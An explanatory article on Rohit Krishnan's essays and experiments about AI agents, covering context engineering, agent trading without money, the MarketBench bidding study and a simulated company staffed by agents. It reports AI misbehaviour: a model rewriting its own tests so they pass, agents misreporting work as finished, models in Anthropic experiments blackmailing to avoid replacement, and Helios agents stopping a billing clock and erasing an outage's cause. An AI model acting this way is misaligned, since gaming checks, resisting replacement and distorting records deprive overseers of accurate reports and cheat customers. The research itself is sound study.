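# Rohit Krishnan on AI agents and the economics of automation

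## What AI agents are and what Krishnan says they need, 2025 to spring 2026

Rohit Krishnan is an engineer and economist who writes *Strange Loop Canon*, a newsletter on technology, economics and business. He has run a hedge fund, worked as a venture capitalist and built start-ups. He also wrote *Building God: Demystifying AI for Decision Makers* (Public Service Podcast, *Rohit Krishnan - Managing AI Agents*, 2026). Freethink, an online magazine that publishes his essays, lists him as chief product officer of the software company Bodo.ai. Since 2025 much of his writing has been about how AI agents behave, what they need to do useful work, and what an economy with a great many of them would look like. He treats them as a new kind of economic actor, which he calls *Homo agenticus*, and studies them partly through experiments.

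### Agents, and two ideas from economics

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps on its own, using tools such as a code runner, files or email. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thinks of agents as language models calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The loop separates an agent from a simple chatbot, which takes a question and returns an answer. An agent can write code, run it, read the error message, change the code and run it again.

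The scaffold is everything around the model that shapes an agent's work: tools, memory, permissions, instructions and checks. The same model can behave quite differently in different scaffolds, so Krishnan calls agents "scaffold-shaped" in *Homo Agenticus*, a May 2026 summary of his findings.

Developers usually charge for a model by the token, a unit of text that is on average a little shorter than an English word. They count both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. A long task can take many rounds of reading and writing, so an agent may use far more tokens than a chatbot answering one question. Besides the price of tokens, Krishnan counts the waiting time and the attention of whoever oversees the work.

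He borrows two ideas from economics to think about how agents deal with one another. Transaction costs, an idea associated with Ronald Coase, are the costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing terms and enforcing the deal. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, argues that AI is collapsing these costs. Krishnan and his frequent co-author, the economist Alex Imas, use the example of buying a car in *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?* The buyer compares models, goes to the dealership, haggles, and perhaps argues about the warranty a year later, and none of that effort goes into making the car. Coase used such costs to explain why companies exist, since it is often cheaper to tell an employee to do something than to find and contract with a stranger each time. If agents could search and bargain for almost nothing, some work now done inside companies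 might move to markets.

Local knowledge is Friedrich Hayek's term for facts that only people close to the work know and that a central planner cannot easily gather. A school caretaker knows which radiator leaks and which teacher stays late on Thursdays. The city's buildings department has no record of this, and if the caretaker wrote it all down, part of the list would be out of date within a month. Hayek argued that prices let people act on such knowledge without first handing it to a planner.

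In *Why Coase needs Hayek*, Krishnan argues that the idea also applies to agents. Copies of one model start out identical, but each fills its context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, with different files, errors and results. After a few hours one copy has information that another lacks. He also connects Coase to Hayek by arguing that cheaper transactions break work into smaller units, which then need either a planner or a market to coordinate them.

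### The 2025 diagnosis: missing context

In *Seeing like an LLM* (July 2025), Krishnan tried to explain why capable models failed in odd ways. He drew on varied examples. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had praised Hitler. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten the tests for its own code so that the code would pass. Anthropic had also put a Claude model in charge of a small vending business, where it planned badly, was easily talked into things and lost money on tungsten cubes. Krishnan was puzzled that this same model could restructure a large program.

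He attributed all of it to the model not having the right information in view and filling the gap itself. Developers first train a model to continue text, then train it to answer questions by the same means. It cannot leave a prompt unprocessed, so when the prompt omits the background, its answer fits whatever background its training makes most plausible. In Krishnan's best example, someone opens a new chat and types only that the United States has dropped bunker-buster bombs on Iran, and the model may treat the report as a lie. The event is not in its training data and nothing in the chat supports it, whereas a person reading the same sentence has seen the week's news.

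Krishnan borrowed the economist Tyler Cowen's phrase "Context is that which is scarce" and argued for what practitioners call context engineering, which covers much more than the wording of a prompt. Whoever sets up the model has to decide which facts matter, what it should keep in memory, what it should know about how earlier answers were received, which tools it can use, and what it should try first and do when stuck. Krishnan claimed only that a model with all of this would be more likely to give the right answer, and that users could test whether it did.

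The explanation works for his Iran example and fairly well for Grok, which was instructed to be politically incorrect and to treat posts on X as search results. It works less well for the rewritten tests. The model could see both the code and the tests, and a training process that rewarded passing tests is the more direct explanation.

His reading of Anthropic's blackmail experiments has a similar weakness. Models placed in a fictional company sometimes blackmailed officials to avoid being replaced, and one widely reported rate was 96%. Krishnan thought the scenarios made the expected behavior so obvious that the models simply played the role written for them. But he also quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test, which is hard to explain if the models were only playing a role.

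By early March 2026, Krishnan's writing on the subject had become a series. *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, by Krishnan and Imas, lists *Seeing like an agent* as Part I, the essay on money as Part II and itself as Part III.

### What had improved by spring 2026

In the spring 2026 podcast interview, Krishnan said that anyone with a question could now give it to something like a research analyst, which had not been true six months earlier. He described the history as a series of small steps. The first widely used chatbots answered questions directly. Users then noticed that answers improved when they asked the model to think step by step, and developers built this habit into reasoning models, which work through several lines of thought before answering and can look something up or run a program along the way. He defined an agent as a reasoning model with a bounded workspace that includes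 a database, somewhere to run code, and internet access.

Krishnan compared agents with Code Interpreter, an early ChatGPT feature that ran code on data the user supplied. By 2026, agents could use almost any data and run almost any code the user permitted. Earlier agents tended to produce a chart and go no further, but Krishnan now got back work that he had to take time to engage with.

This partly solves the 2025 problem, because an agent that can search files and the web can collect some of the missing context itself. More information would not fix most of the faults Krishnan focused on in 2026.

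### A graduate student on the first day

Krishnan compared an agent to a very clever graduate student on the first day of a job, afraid of losing it. A human recruit gains confidence by day 10 or day 60 and starts to work out how things are done, but for an agent it is always day one. He described an agent's day 60 as "day one with a lot of Markdown files", meaning the plain-text notes an agent can write for its own later use.

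The fear is a figure of speech for a pattern in the output. When asked for hypotheses, an agent tends to offer small, respectable extensions of what most people already accept, which Krishnan calls "the average plus epsilon". That is a reasonable default for looking up a fact but a poor one for research. He attributes this tendency partly to training, which he doesn't think was entirely mistaken, since nobody wants a system that is wildly confident from the start.

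A second, less noticeable fault is that an agent asked a hard question may change the measure and answer an easier one. If asked whether a price cut raised profits, for instance, it might report that sales went up. The answer looks complete, and only someone who remembers the original question will notice the switch.

Krishnan also complains that agents run dozens of smoke tests, quick checks that a program starts and does not crash, instead of one proper test of whether the result is right. In *Homo Agenticus* he adds that agents report work as done without making sure that it is. In his bidding experiments, they also predicted their own success poorly.

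The notes fail because using a model does not ordinarily change its weights, the numbers set during training. A note therefore affects an agent's behaviour only when the agent reads it into its context, and Krishnan points out that it has to be the right note at the right time. A person who has been through one bad product launch is wary of the next without having to look up notes on the first. Krishnan regarded continual learning, in which a model would update itself from its own work, as unsolved in spring 2026.

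These are Krishnan's impressions as a heavy user. He doesn't count how often each fault occurs, and some of the faults may depend on the scaffold. He says he can barely get an agent to delete its own leftover test files, while other users report agents that wiped everything on their computers. He suspects the two are related but does not say how.

The faults and the argument about context together imply what an agent needs. It needs context because it fills gaps with guesses and carries little over from one day to the next. It needs tools because without a database or a code runner it can draw only on its training and the prompt. Its permissions must specify which files it may delete. Its work must be checked from outside, against the question the user asked, because an agent that chooses its own tests may well choose easy ones.

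An agent also needs a person who rejects the first safe answer, asks for a stranger hypothesis and knows what the work is for. Krishnan thinks much of the remaining difficulty lies here. He says clients of consultants and lawyers rarely know what they want and are paying to find out. Many people ask an agent one question, dislike the reply and leave. The person need not be a programmer. When someone in private equity told him "I'm non-technical", Krishnan objected that anyone who can read a report critically and look up the jargon could do it. He did agree with his interviewer that building an application takes more, since a user who doesn't understand how the parts of a system fit together may get something that runs, but terribly.

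### The fossil record

Krishnan's main example began when his youngest son asked whether Spinosaurus, the much earlier Dimetrodon and today's sailfish are related, since the first two had tall sails on their backs and the sailfish has something similar. They are not close relatives. Similar features can evolve separately, which biologists call convergence. Krishnan turned this into a question that data could help answer: do animal communities in different places grow more alike when the climate becomes unstable? He guessed that they would, because volatile conditions would force animals down narrower evolutionary paths. His guess was based on an older hunch that shifting tectonic plates drive much of evolution.

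Krishnan found databases of fossils and of past climates, and the agent, mostly OpenAI's Codex, took over from there. It could write the queries and Python code, convert both kinds of record to a common format, run the comparisons and return graphs, tables or prose as he preferred. An analysis took between half an hour and three hours. Krishnan did most of this after his children were in bed, replying every half hour or so when the agent responded. He says a user can also leave it seven questions to work through overnight. He estimates that before agents, the job would have taken a lab or several graduate students weeks or months.

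He supplied the question, the guess and a series of decisions. The most important was to restrict the study to marine life, after he learned that the land fossils in the database had too few annotations to be of much use. He then divided the study by era (Paleozoic, Mesozoic and Cenozoic) and by location. He also read each result, asked whether it made sense and changed the question when it did not.

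The day-one faults could do damage in a project like this one. A computer can't test whether animals in different places became "more alike" until someone defines likeness as a number. Krishnan was interested in function, meaning whether the animals came to live in the same ways. If an agent counted shared species instead and didn't say so, it would produce a clean graph of the wrong measure, and a reader couldn't detect the switch from the graph alone.

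The analysis turned up a pattern Krishnan had not been looking for. The Paleozoic seas appeared fairly simple, and the Cenozoic seas so settled that little could disrupt them. The Mesozoic seemed to fall in between, in what he called a sweet spot of transition. Dividing a dataset by enough eras and places will produce some subset that looks special by chance, and the usual remedy is to test the idea on records that weren't used to form it. Krishnan himself emphasized the effort involved, saying he would never have gone into that much detail if it had been difficult. His story is better evidence of how ease affected what he chose to investigate than of anything about the Mesozoic.

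### Why coding came first

The work in the fossil project was mostly programming, which is what agents do best. Krishnan gives two main reasons for this. The first is that programming offers verifiable rewards, meaning that developers can automatically check whether a program runs, so they can score huge numbers of attempts and train on the scores. The second is that programming is very lucrative. He pointed to Anthropic's annualised revenue, which he put loosely at $45 billion, up from roughly nothing in about a year.

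The AI companies say they want everyone as a customer, but Krishnan thinks that at an investment bank, for example, their users are still the programmers, not the bankers. The products' design reflects this, with terminal windows and jargon that put off people who could otherwise manage well by typing what they want into a text box.

Rewarding a model automatically for passing tests can train it to pass them without writing good code, which may explain two of Krishnan's own examples, the rewritten tests of 2025 and the endless smoke tests of 2026. Even in code, Krishnan says, an agent can make almost exactly the change a user asked for and break something elsewhere, so somebody has to keep the whole system in mind. In other professions there may be nothing to score. Krishnan says he has used lawyers for 20 years and still does not know whether their advice was any good.

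## Experiments with money and bidding, to April 2026

The "Coasean singularity" is the idea that agents could make transaction costs so small that people no longer need some familiar market institutions. Brokers, marketplaces and even money exist partly because people have little time to search and haggle, but agents can do far more of both. Krishnan tested two parts of the idea. He and Imas studied whether agents could trade without money, and he and another economist, Andrey Fradkin, then studied whether agents can assess themselves well enough to bid for work.

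*The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 paper by Shahidi, Rusak, Fradkin and two others, gives reasons both to take the idea seriously and to doubt it. An agent can compare thousands of options and keep negotiating long after a person would have settled. The paper's example is an agent that starts bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for summer 2027. But making actions easier can also congest a market. When a tailored job application takes almost no effort to write, employers receive far more of them and find it harder to pick the right person. Price differences between sellers also mostly survived the internet, though many economists had expected it to eliminate them.

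### Trading without money

The usual explanation for money is the coincidence of wants. In Krishnan and Imas's example, Alex grows apples and wants chickens, while Rohit has chickens and wants an electric toothbrush. To get the chickens, Alex must find somebody who has a toothbrush and wants apples. With money, he can sell the apples to anyone and pay Rohit, who can buy a toothbrush from anyone.

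Barter gets harder quickly as a market grows. N traders form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so eight traders form 28 pairs, twelve form 66, and doubling the market roughly quadruples the number of pairs. But if each trader wants one good picked at random from the others' goods, the number of pairs who can swap directly averages only about 0.5, whether the market has ten traders or ten thousand. Everyone else depends on a chain of trades in which somebody accepts a good only to pass it on.

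Krishnan and Imas published their experiment by early March 2026, probably that winter. Each of N agents started with its own good and had a different one as its target. Each agent could take one action per round, and it succeeded if it ended up with its target good.

Krishnan and Imas began with pure barter, which worked for very small groups, but with 8 to 12 agents the success rate fell below 50%. Next they added a central planner, a hub meant to know everything the agents knew, but this helped only slightly. They interpret this as the problem Hayek described. That seems to give Hayek too much credit, because his planner fails for lack of information. A planner with a full list of what everyone has and wants only needs to send each good to the agent that wants it. The later success of the exchange suggests that such an assignment existed, so the fault probably lay in how the agents made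 or carried out the plan.

In the third set-up, agents could issue IOUs. The anthropologist David Graeber argued that IOUs and barter served people well enough before states promoted money, and Krishnan and Imas wanted to see whether an IOU would start to circulate as a currency. The agents completed a few trades and acknowledged in conversation that a common currency was the smart solution, but no IOU became money. In the comments on Strange Loop Canon, someone who was evidently one of the authors replied that the agents "never made the leap" until somebody told them what the money was and to use it. One reader suspected that the agents lacked the pressures that push people toward money, such as memories of failed barter, a reputation to protect and deadlines. The agents did have plenty of time, but the experiment didn't test whether adding such pressures would lead them to adopt money.

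Finally, Krishnan and Imas built an exchange where agents could post bids and offers in a common unit. Every agent obtained what it was trading for, and the work grew in proportion to the number of agents, because each agent dealt with one hub instead of searching through all the others. With eight agents, the hub handled 23 incoming and 23 outgoing messages.

Prices stayed fixed in that eight-agent run, so it demonstrates the value of a shared unit and a clearing house but provides little evidence about the role Hayek gave prices, which is to move when conditions change. Krishnan and Imas also warn that they assumed an exchange that works smoothly. A real one would have agents short of funds, agents with unequal computing power, and perhaps several national currencies.

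Other simulations suggest that these frictions matter. In the open-source simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), leading models came close to the best possible outcome, but only when search worked ideally, and results got much worse as the market grew. The models also strongly favored the first proposal they received, which made the speed of a reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as its quality. Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, warn that agents trading with one another can amplify volatility and hide deception on a large scale.

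A reader on Strange Loop Canon made a more basic objection, that the Coasean singularity is a claim about superhuman agents and these agents were not superhuman. The reader compared the experiment to watching babies in a room fail to cooperate, which would not show how adults organize an economy. That is a fair limit on the experiment, and a more capable agent might well propose a currency or write a short program to match everybody up. The reader also conceded that the claim about superhuman agents may be impossible to falsify. Krishnan and Imas make a narrower claim, that the agents of the time needed people to design their institutions, including identity, payment, standard price quotes, reputation and clearing houses.

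The experiment also made trade more attractive than it often is, because every agent started with something it didn't want and had to deal with others. Agents doing real work can often do the whole job themselves, and Krishnan describes them as "autarkic by default". Komoroske (2025), in *Bits and Bobs 12/15/25*, reports that Krishnan had trouble getting agents to trade even when they would clearly have gained from it. Komoroske suggests that trade is useful when time is short and the partners have different abilities, while copies of one model have the same abilities and endless patience. They might have more to trade once each had built up its own useful experience.

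### What a bidder has to know

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) examines markets for work rather than goods. Most systems with several agents have a central controller that assigns tasks. In a market, agents would bid for each task instead, which could be better if an agent knows something about its chances on a particular task that the buyer does not.

A made-up example shows how much an agent's ability to predict its own success could be worth. Suppose a software repair is worth $1. A cheap agent costs $0.10 per attempt and can do 60% of repairs, a better one costs $0.30 and can do 80%, and their successes are independent. Hiring only the cheap agent or only the better one earns the buyer an average of $0.50 per repair, and hiring both every time earns $0.52. If each agent could correctly predict whether it would succeed, the buyer could use the cheap one whenever it would succeed,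 the better one when only it would, and neither when both would fail. The average gain would then rise to about $0.76.

All of the extra gain comes from what the agents know. If they guess, or repeat a success rate the buyer has already looked up, their bids add nothing. They also have to be honest. Auction designers can encourage honesty by paying the winner an amount that doesn't depend on its own bid, so it gains nothing by exaggerating, but no payment rule can make an agent report something it doesn't know.

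### Six models and 93 repairs

Fradkin and Krishnan asked six models to estimate their chance of fixing each of 93 bugs in one attempt and how many tokens they would need. The bugs came from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, with tests that check each fix. Fradkin and Krishnan then compared the estimates with actual runs and calculated how often each model would have won in a simulated auction.

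| Model | Mean stated chance | Actual pass rate | Tokens forecast | Tokens used | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
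| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

The six models performed about equally well, with pass rates from 75.3% to 80.6%, but their mean stated confidence ranged from 61.4% to 92.9%. Their forecasts of their own token use were all too low, and Gemini's was about a thirtieth of the actual figure.

A market needs forecasts that identify which tasks a model will fail, as well as being accurate on average. Fradkin and Krishnan compared each model's forecasts with a baseline that predicted the model's average pass rate for every task. Only the two Claude models beat the baseline. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six, had a squared error just 6% lower than the baseline's.

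In the simulated auction, a formula turned each forecast into a bid. The agent pays for its tokens whatever happens, pays a $2 penalty if it fails, and collects the price only if it succeeds. With p as its stated chance of success, it breaks even when

bid = (token cost + $2 × (1 − p)) / p

Each model bid alone against a buyer whose highest acceptable price was a random amount between $0 and $1. The model won if its bid was at or below that price.

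A model that succeeds 80.6% of the time and whose tokens cost $0.10 would bid about $0.61 and win about 39% of auctions if its stated chance of success were accurate. With a stated chance of 92.9%, Gemini's average, it would bid about $0.26 and win about 74%. With a stated chance of 63.2%, GPT-5.2's average, it would bid about $1.32, more than any buyer would pay. At that token cost, a model needs a stated chance of at least 70% to win any auctions.

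Gemini 3 Pro Preview won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although both solved 80.6% of the tasks. Gemini did even better than the example because its estimates of token use were so low. With a token cost near zero, its bid falls to about $0.15, which would win about 85% of the time. GPT-5.2 won occasionally because its confidence varied from task to task.

All six models earned less than they would have with perfect knowledge of which tasks they could solve. GPT-5.2 made $0.006 per task when it could have made $0.385. Gemini had the highest reported profit, about $0.30 per task, but this is hard to reconcile with the $2 penalty. A model that wins so often and fails about a fifth of its tasks should lose most of its income to penalties.

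The calibration test also has a problem. The pass rates came from a scaffold in which models could run the tests, read the results and revise their code. By the paper's description, the models saw the bug report and the commands for checking a fix before making their forecasts, but not a description of those tools. A model that assumed it would write a single patch would reasonably expect to use few tokens and to fail more often. When Fradkin and Krishnan later ran GPT-5.2 in a more basic scaffold, it solved 48% of a 50-task subset, even with two attempts per task. Its forecast of 63.2%, which was too low for the first scaffold, may have been too high for this one.

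### Sending work to the right model

A second experiment used that basic scaffold, in which each attempt produced a single patch with no chance to run tests and revise. The six models bid on the same 50 tasks. The system scored the bids by stated chance of success, asking price and expected cost, then gave each task to the highest-scoring bidder. If that model failed, a different one got the second attempt.

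This market solved 29 tasks, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 working alone with two attempts per task. The market solved 11 that GPT-5.2 didn't, and GPT-5.2 solved 6 that the market didn't. If the two systems were equally good, a gap this large would occur about 30% of the time.

The bidding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Fradkin and Krishnan replaced it with a central router, a single call to GPT-5.2-pro that assigned tasks to the same six workers. The router solved 27 tasks, while a rerun of the market solved 23. They therefore credit the market's first result mainly to having a variety of models, since one model may fix a bug that another can't. In the rerun, the overconfident Gemini won more of the work, taking it from better-suited models, and did it poorly.

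The two market runs used nearly the same set-up, but their results differed by six tasks, more than the original five-task lead over GPT-5.2. With only 50 tasks, luck can produce differences as large as those the experiment was meant to measure. In the spring 2026 podcast *Rohit Krishnan*, he nevertheless said it was "very clear" that variety helps with difficult questions. The idea is plausible, but the paper calls its evidence only suggestive.

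Better tools made a bigger difference than any of the routing methods. Working alone, GPT-5.2 solved 37 of the 50 tasks in the stronger scaffold. In another run, through Codex and with twice the time limit, it solved 35 but used 321 million tokens, compared with under 6 million in the first market run.

### Can models learn to judge themselves?

Fradkin and Krishnan also gave each model a short card with its own history. The card listed the model's pass rate and confidence on the other tasks, and how far it had underestimated its token use. Where there was enough data, the card added the model's record on the same software project. Before one task, for example, Claude Opus 4.5's card showed that it had passed 85.7% of 21 other tasks from that project while giving itself a 68% chance on average.

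The cards raised the models' mean stated confidence from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual pass rate of 79%. The typical gap between stated confidence and results fell from about 11 percentage points to 6, and the token forecasts became less unrealistic. The six models together still did slightly worse than a forecaster who gave the average pass rate every time. Profit per task hardly changed, from $0.085 to $0.082. In the 50-task market, a stricter version of the card brought the total to 28, within the range of the two runs without it.

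The card mostly corrected the models' overall confidence, which a buyer with the same records could have done without asking the models. It did much less to improve their predictions of which tasks they would fail.

In the podcast, Krishnan said that a leading model asked to design a test for itself tends to aim at what models could do six months or a year earlier. He blamed the training data, which describe older models. That could explain why the GPT models were underconfident, though not why Gemini was so confident. He thought further training could probably help, as it had already made models better at saying when they don't know an answer. But a general-purpose model has to judge its ability at many different tasks. It might accurately predict how well it writes Python but not whether its jokes would work in New Zealand.

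The figures describe models from around the start of 2026. Developers have since replaced all six, and newer models may judge their own abilities better. Self-assessment seems worth training. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a gig economy where agents could either bid for jobs or spend a round training. The agents that earned more tended to assess their own skills accurately, keep track of rivals and plan ahead. Prompts that encouraged all three habits gave agents 1.5 times the market share they got with standard prompts. Because the prompts combined the habits, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from self-assessment.

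### Hayek and the single superintelligence

Krishnan still expects markets to be useful if agents learn to judge their own abilities. Until then, he says, they are stuck in a hierarchy where one agent assigns work to others. Passing notes is no substitute, because the notes pile up until each agent has to read a very long text before it can start. A price or some other money-like signal would be much shorter. He thinks large groups of agents could then organize themselves around open-ended problems, where progress comes from many failures and from ideas found in unrelated work.

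He also uses Hayek to argue against the idea of a single all-knowing, self-sufficient superintelligence. AI labs, for example, have more data and more reason to automate their research than almost anyone, yet in spring 2026 they still relied on people for knowledge the models lacked, such as the fact that waiting a month would get the team three times as many chips. People's wants also keep changing. Krishnan expects "a pantheon" and thinks three superintelligences working together would probably beat one enormous one.

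The economics blog Knowledge Problem, which cites the money experiment, similarly argues that agents move local knowledge without eliminating it. Some goes into the user's instructions and some into the model's guesses. The rest emerges only when the user sees the result and realizes it isn't what they meant.

*MarketBench* is awkward evidence for this view because Hayek's argument depends on agents having local knowledge. Most of these models predicted their own success less accurately than a buyer could have from their average scores. Fradkin and Krishnan reply that each agent also has its own scaffold, which no central buyer can see in full when agents belong to different owners. Their market couldn't test this because a single operator chose the workers and paid all the costs.

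For now they favour a mixture of market and central control, in which agents bid and the buyer gives more weight to those whose past forecasts were accurate. They also think one price per task may be too simple, because an agent's chance of success depends on how much computing it can use. Each agent could instead list its chance of success at each computing budget, and the buyer could save runs like the 321-million-token one for the tasks that need them.

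## A simulated company staffed by agents, April and May 2026

Companies that use several agents mostly give each a fixed role, such as engineer or finance controller, instead of letting them bid for work. In Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, Krishnan asked whether agents that behave well alone can produce a bad result when they work together in fixed roles. He invented a company, Helios Field Services, staffed it with five agents and gave them a customer's outage to handle.

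### The outage at Helios

Krishnan ran the company in *VEI*, his simulator of the software a business uses. It links copies of tools such as Slack, email and ticket queues, so an action in one can change what appears in the others. It can restart a scenario from the same seed, a number that determines how the simulated world unfolds. In Strange Loop Canon's *Can we build a management flight simulator?*, Krishnan described the simulator as being at a very early stage, "closer to GPT2 and not o3". OpenAI released those two models six years apart.

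The customer was Clearwater Medical. Helios's billing system used a service-level agreement (SLA) clock to measure how long an outage lasted. Once the outage passed a set limit, Helios was supposed to open a credit for the customer and a review of the case. If somebody stopped the clock too early, the billing system would show that Helios owed nothing.

The agents were an operations lead, a finance controller, an engineering lead, a customer lead and a risk and compliance officer. Each could see and change different parts of the company's systems, and evidence about the outage arrived over several rounds.

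The delay came from a decision to hold an approval. The finance agent wrote a line about "release timing" that left out the decision. The engineering agent read that line and wrote its own about the release sequence, which also didn't mention the hold. The operations agent read engineering's version, changed the work order to "monitoring" and added a note about a handoff. Each version was a plausible summary for the department that wrote it.

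In round 5 all five agents received the decisive evidence, but none corrected the record. They produced five more write-ups that kept to the earlier story, and by round 6 the company's account of the outage no longer included its cause. The agents stopped the clock even though the outage had run past the limit, and the reason they entered for the change contradicted it. Krishnan says we would call this misconduct in a human manager.

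Adding or removing pressure from the company's leadership made no apparent difference. When Krishnan gave the whole scenario to a single agent, with the same seeds, the agent didn't drift. He concluded that the agents were individually aligned and that the failure came from putting them together.

In the podcast *Rohit Krishnan*, Krishnan said the agents repeatedly watered down the facts, then failed to update them because none of them thought it was their job. He thinks people are much better at this. He guesses that a job description covers perhaps 30% of what an employee does, and the rest is noticing that something needs doing. He also finds that an agent will often recognize a mistake when asked about it, but not otherwise.

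### How far the result goes

Krishnan had to try several scenarios before he produced this failure. When the test looked like an invitation to lie about the cause, the agents were cautious. When the evidence of a serious fault was easy to see, they kept the higher severity rating. An early version included official controls for the clock, but their correct use was too obvious and the agents set the clock properly. Krishnan reports "multiple cases" of the failure after fixing these problems, but he doesn't give the number of runs or how many drifted, so the experiment shows that a team can fail this way but not how often.

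Two features that Krishnan removed from early versions of the simulation suggest remedies for drift. In some versions, every agent could see the same lasting memo, and the company behaved like a group editing one note. In others, the prompts told agents to read carefully and revise stale explanations. He removed both because he wanted to test for drift, not for whether agents follow instructions. A real company that wanted accurate records could easily use them.

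The single-agent run also differs from the team run in two ways, either of which could explain why it did better. One agent doing all five jobs can't leave a correction to someone else, and it doesn't depend on other agents' summaries. Round 5 suggests that the first difference, responsibility, mattered more, because by then all five agents on the team had the evidence and still did nothing. But part of the team's failure was individual, since an agent that stops a clock for a reason that contradicts stopping it has made a mistake regardless of what the other agents wrote.

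### Anthropic's twelve tasks

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), mostly researchers at Anthropic, measured a related failure in a much larger experiment, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They compared teams of agents with single agents running the same model. By "aligned" they mean that the behaviour fits the developer's published rules, in this case Claude's constitution. All 12 tasks set a business goal against an ethical one.

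Ten of the scenarios took place in an AI consultancy, where managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced a proposal for a client. Shen and colleagues based each client's problem on a large enforcement action by a different US federal agency, so they knew a real company had been tempted by the unethical answer. Language models graded the proposals on business value and ethics. The researchers ran each of these scenarios 15 times.

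The other two tasks, run 50 times each, used a software team in which a project manager divided the work among coding agents. In one, the team built a news recommender to maximize views, using data in which false articles tended to get more views. In the other, it built a system to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

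With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than a single agent. The gap was especially large when a regional bank asked for help making more money from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report in their blog summary that the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. It refused to target the most profitable borrowers and suggested financial health programmes instead. The team planned to find customers in low-income areas and keep offering them refinancing, and scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics.

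A refusal gets a perfect ethics score, so the gap could have arisen just because single agents refuse more often. Leaving out the refusals reduced it from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. Human raters, who were crowdworkers and not ethicists, also scored 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. They gave the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72, a somewhat smaller gap than the automatic grader's 0.42 and 0.85.

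Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the newer Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than single agents, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
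| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

The gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis task, but didn't shrink at all in the news task. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores with or without a team. GPT-5-mini did worse on business as a team because its agents couldn't reliably send emails in the right format.

Krishnan wrote that harms like the one at Helios arise "purely from organisational topology", meaning the way the agents are connected, though he also blamed the agents' own peculiarities. Anthropic's results suggest that the peculiarities matter more. The consultancy's ethical deficit nearly disappeared when the researchers changed only the model. They also sampled 90 consultancies of different sizes and structures and found that structure had little effect.

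The transcripts do support his explanation of what goes wrong. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering them. Some agents ignored colleagues who raised concerns and left them out of later emails. In one run of the news task, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking algorithm approved a colleague's script that favoured misinformation, without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers often approved work after only running the existing tests.

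### What a company of agents needs

In *Homo Agenticus*, Krishnan generalized his observations about agents into a list that he planned to keep updating. He describes them as absorbed in their roles. They follow the letter of an instruction where an employee might improvise to serve its purpose, and they can be so careful about rules that they become passive. They also prefer to work alone, as his trading experiments had suggested. Agents don't consult anyone either when they stick to a small job or when they try to do everything themselves, so the two habits are less contradictory than they may seem.

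Krishnan argues that a group of agents isn't automatically a company, just as a group of smart people isn't. Prompts can't keep the agents coordinated, because they don't bind agents that come later or leave a record those agents can trust. A company of agents needs shared records, a clear owner for each piece of work, approvals before important changes, and escalation paths that settle who hears about a problem an agent can't resolve. At Helios, an agent that owned the clock would have had the job of restarting it in round 5. He speculates that one agent could be responsible for keeping the company's state correct.

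His work with Enron's emails, which litigation made public, led him to similar conclusions. In *Rohit Krishnan*, he describes having agents play the company's executives. Older models couldn't handle 50 email chains at once. Newer ones could read and answer a message but soon forgot which project it belonged to. He thinks a larger context window wouldn't fully solve this, because information in a company arrives in snippets that people are expected to put in context themselves. Agents need someone to tell them who each person is, who owns which work and who may speak to outsiders.

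Approvals are hard to get right. Krishnan considers agents poor judges and auditors because they readily accept the framing of whoever pushes back. The approvals in Anthropic's software team had much the same weakness. People could do the checking, but Krishnan jokes that everybody will need several jobs if they have to watch every agent as closely as he watched the one on his fossil project. Adding more rules also has a drawback, since he finds that agents under too much structure stop trading and making decisions.

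### One agent, a hub or a market

The usual central controller, or hub, splits up a job, gives the parts to workers and combines their answers. On the fossil project, for example, one worker could have cleaned the climate data and another the fossil records before a third agent merged them. This works if the hub can divide the job properly at the start, but a bad division can make the final answer wrong even if every worker does well.

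Krishnan tested this arrangement in *Why Coase needs Hayek*. He says he wrote 15 tasks, divided equally among coding, reasoning and synthesis. A strong model working alone averaged 7.2 out of 10 and cost $1.69 in total. A hub with three workers, which also criticized and revised the result, averaged 6.7 and cost $5.33. In a third arrangement, three models bid for each task, and another could try if the first failed. This market averaged 7.2 and cost $1.34.

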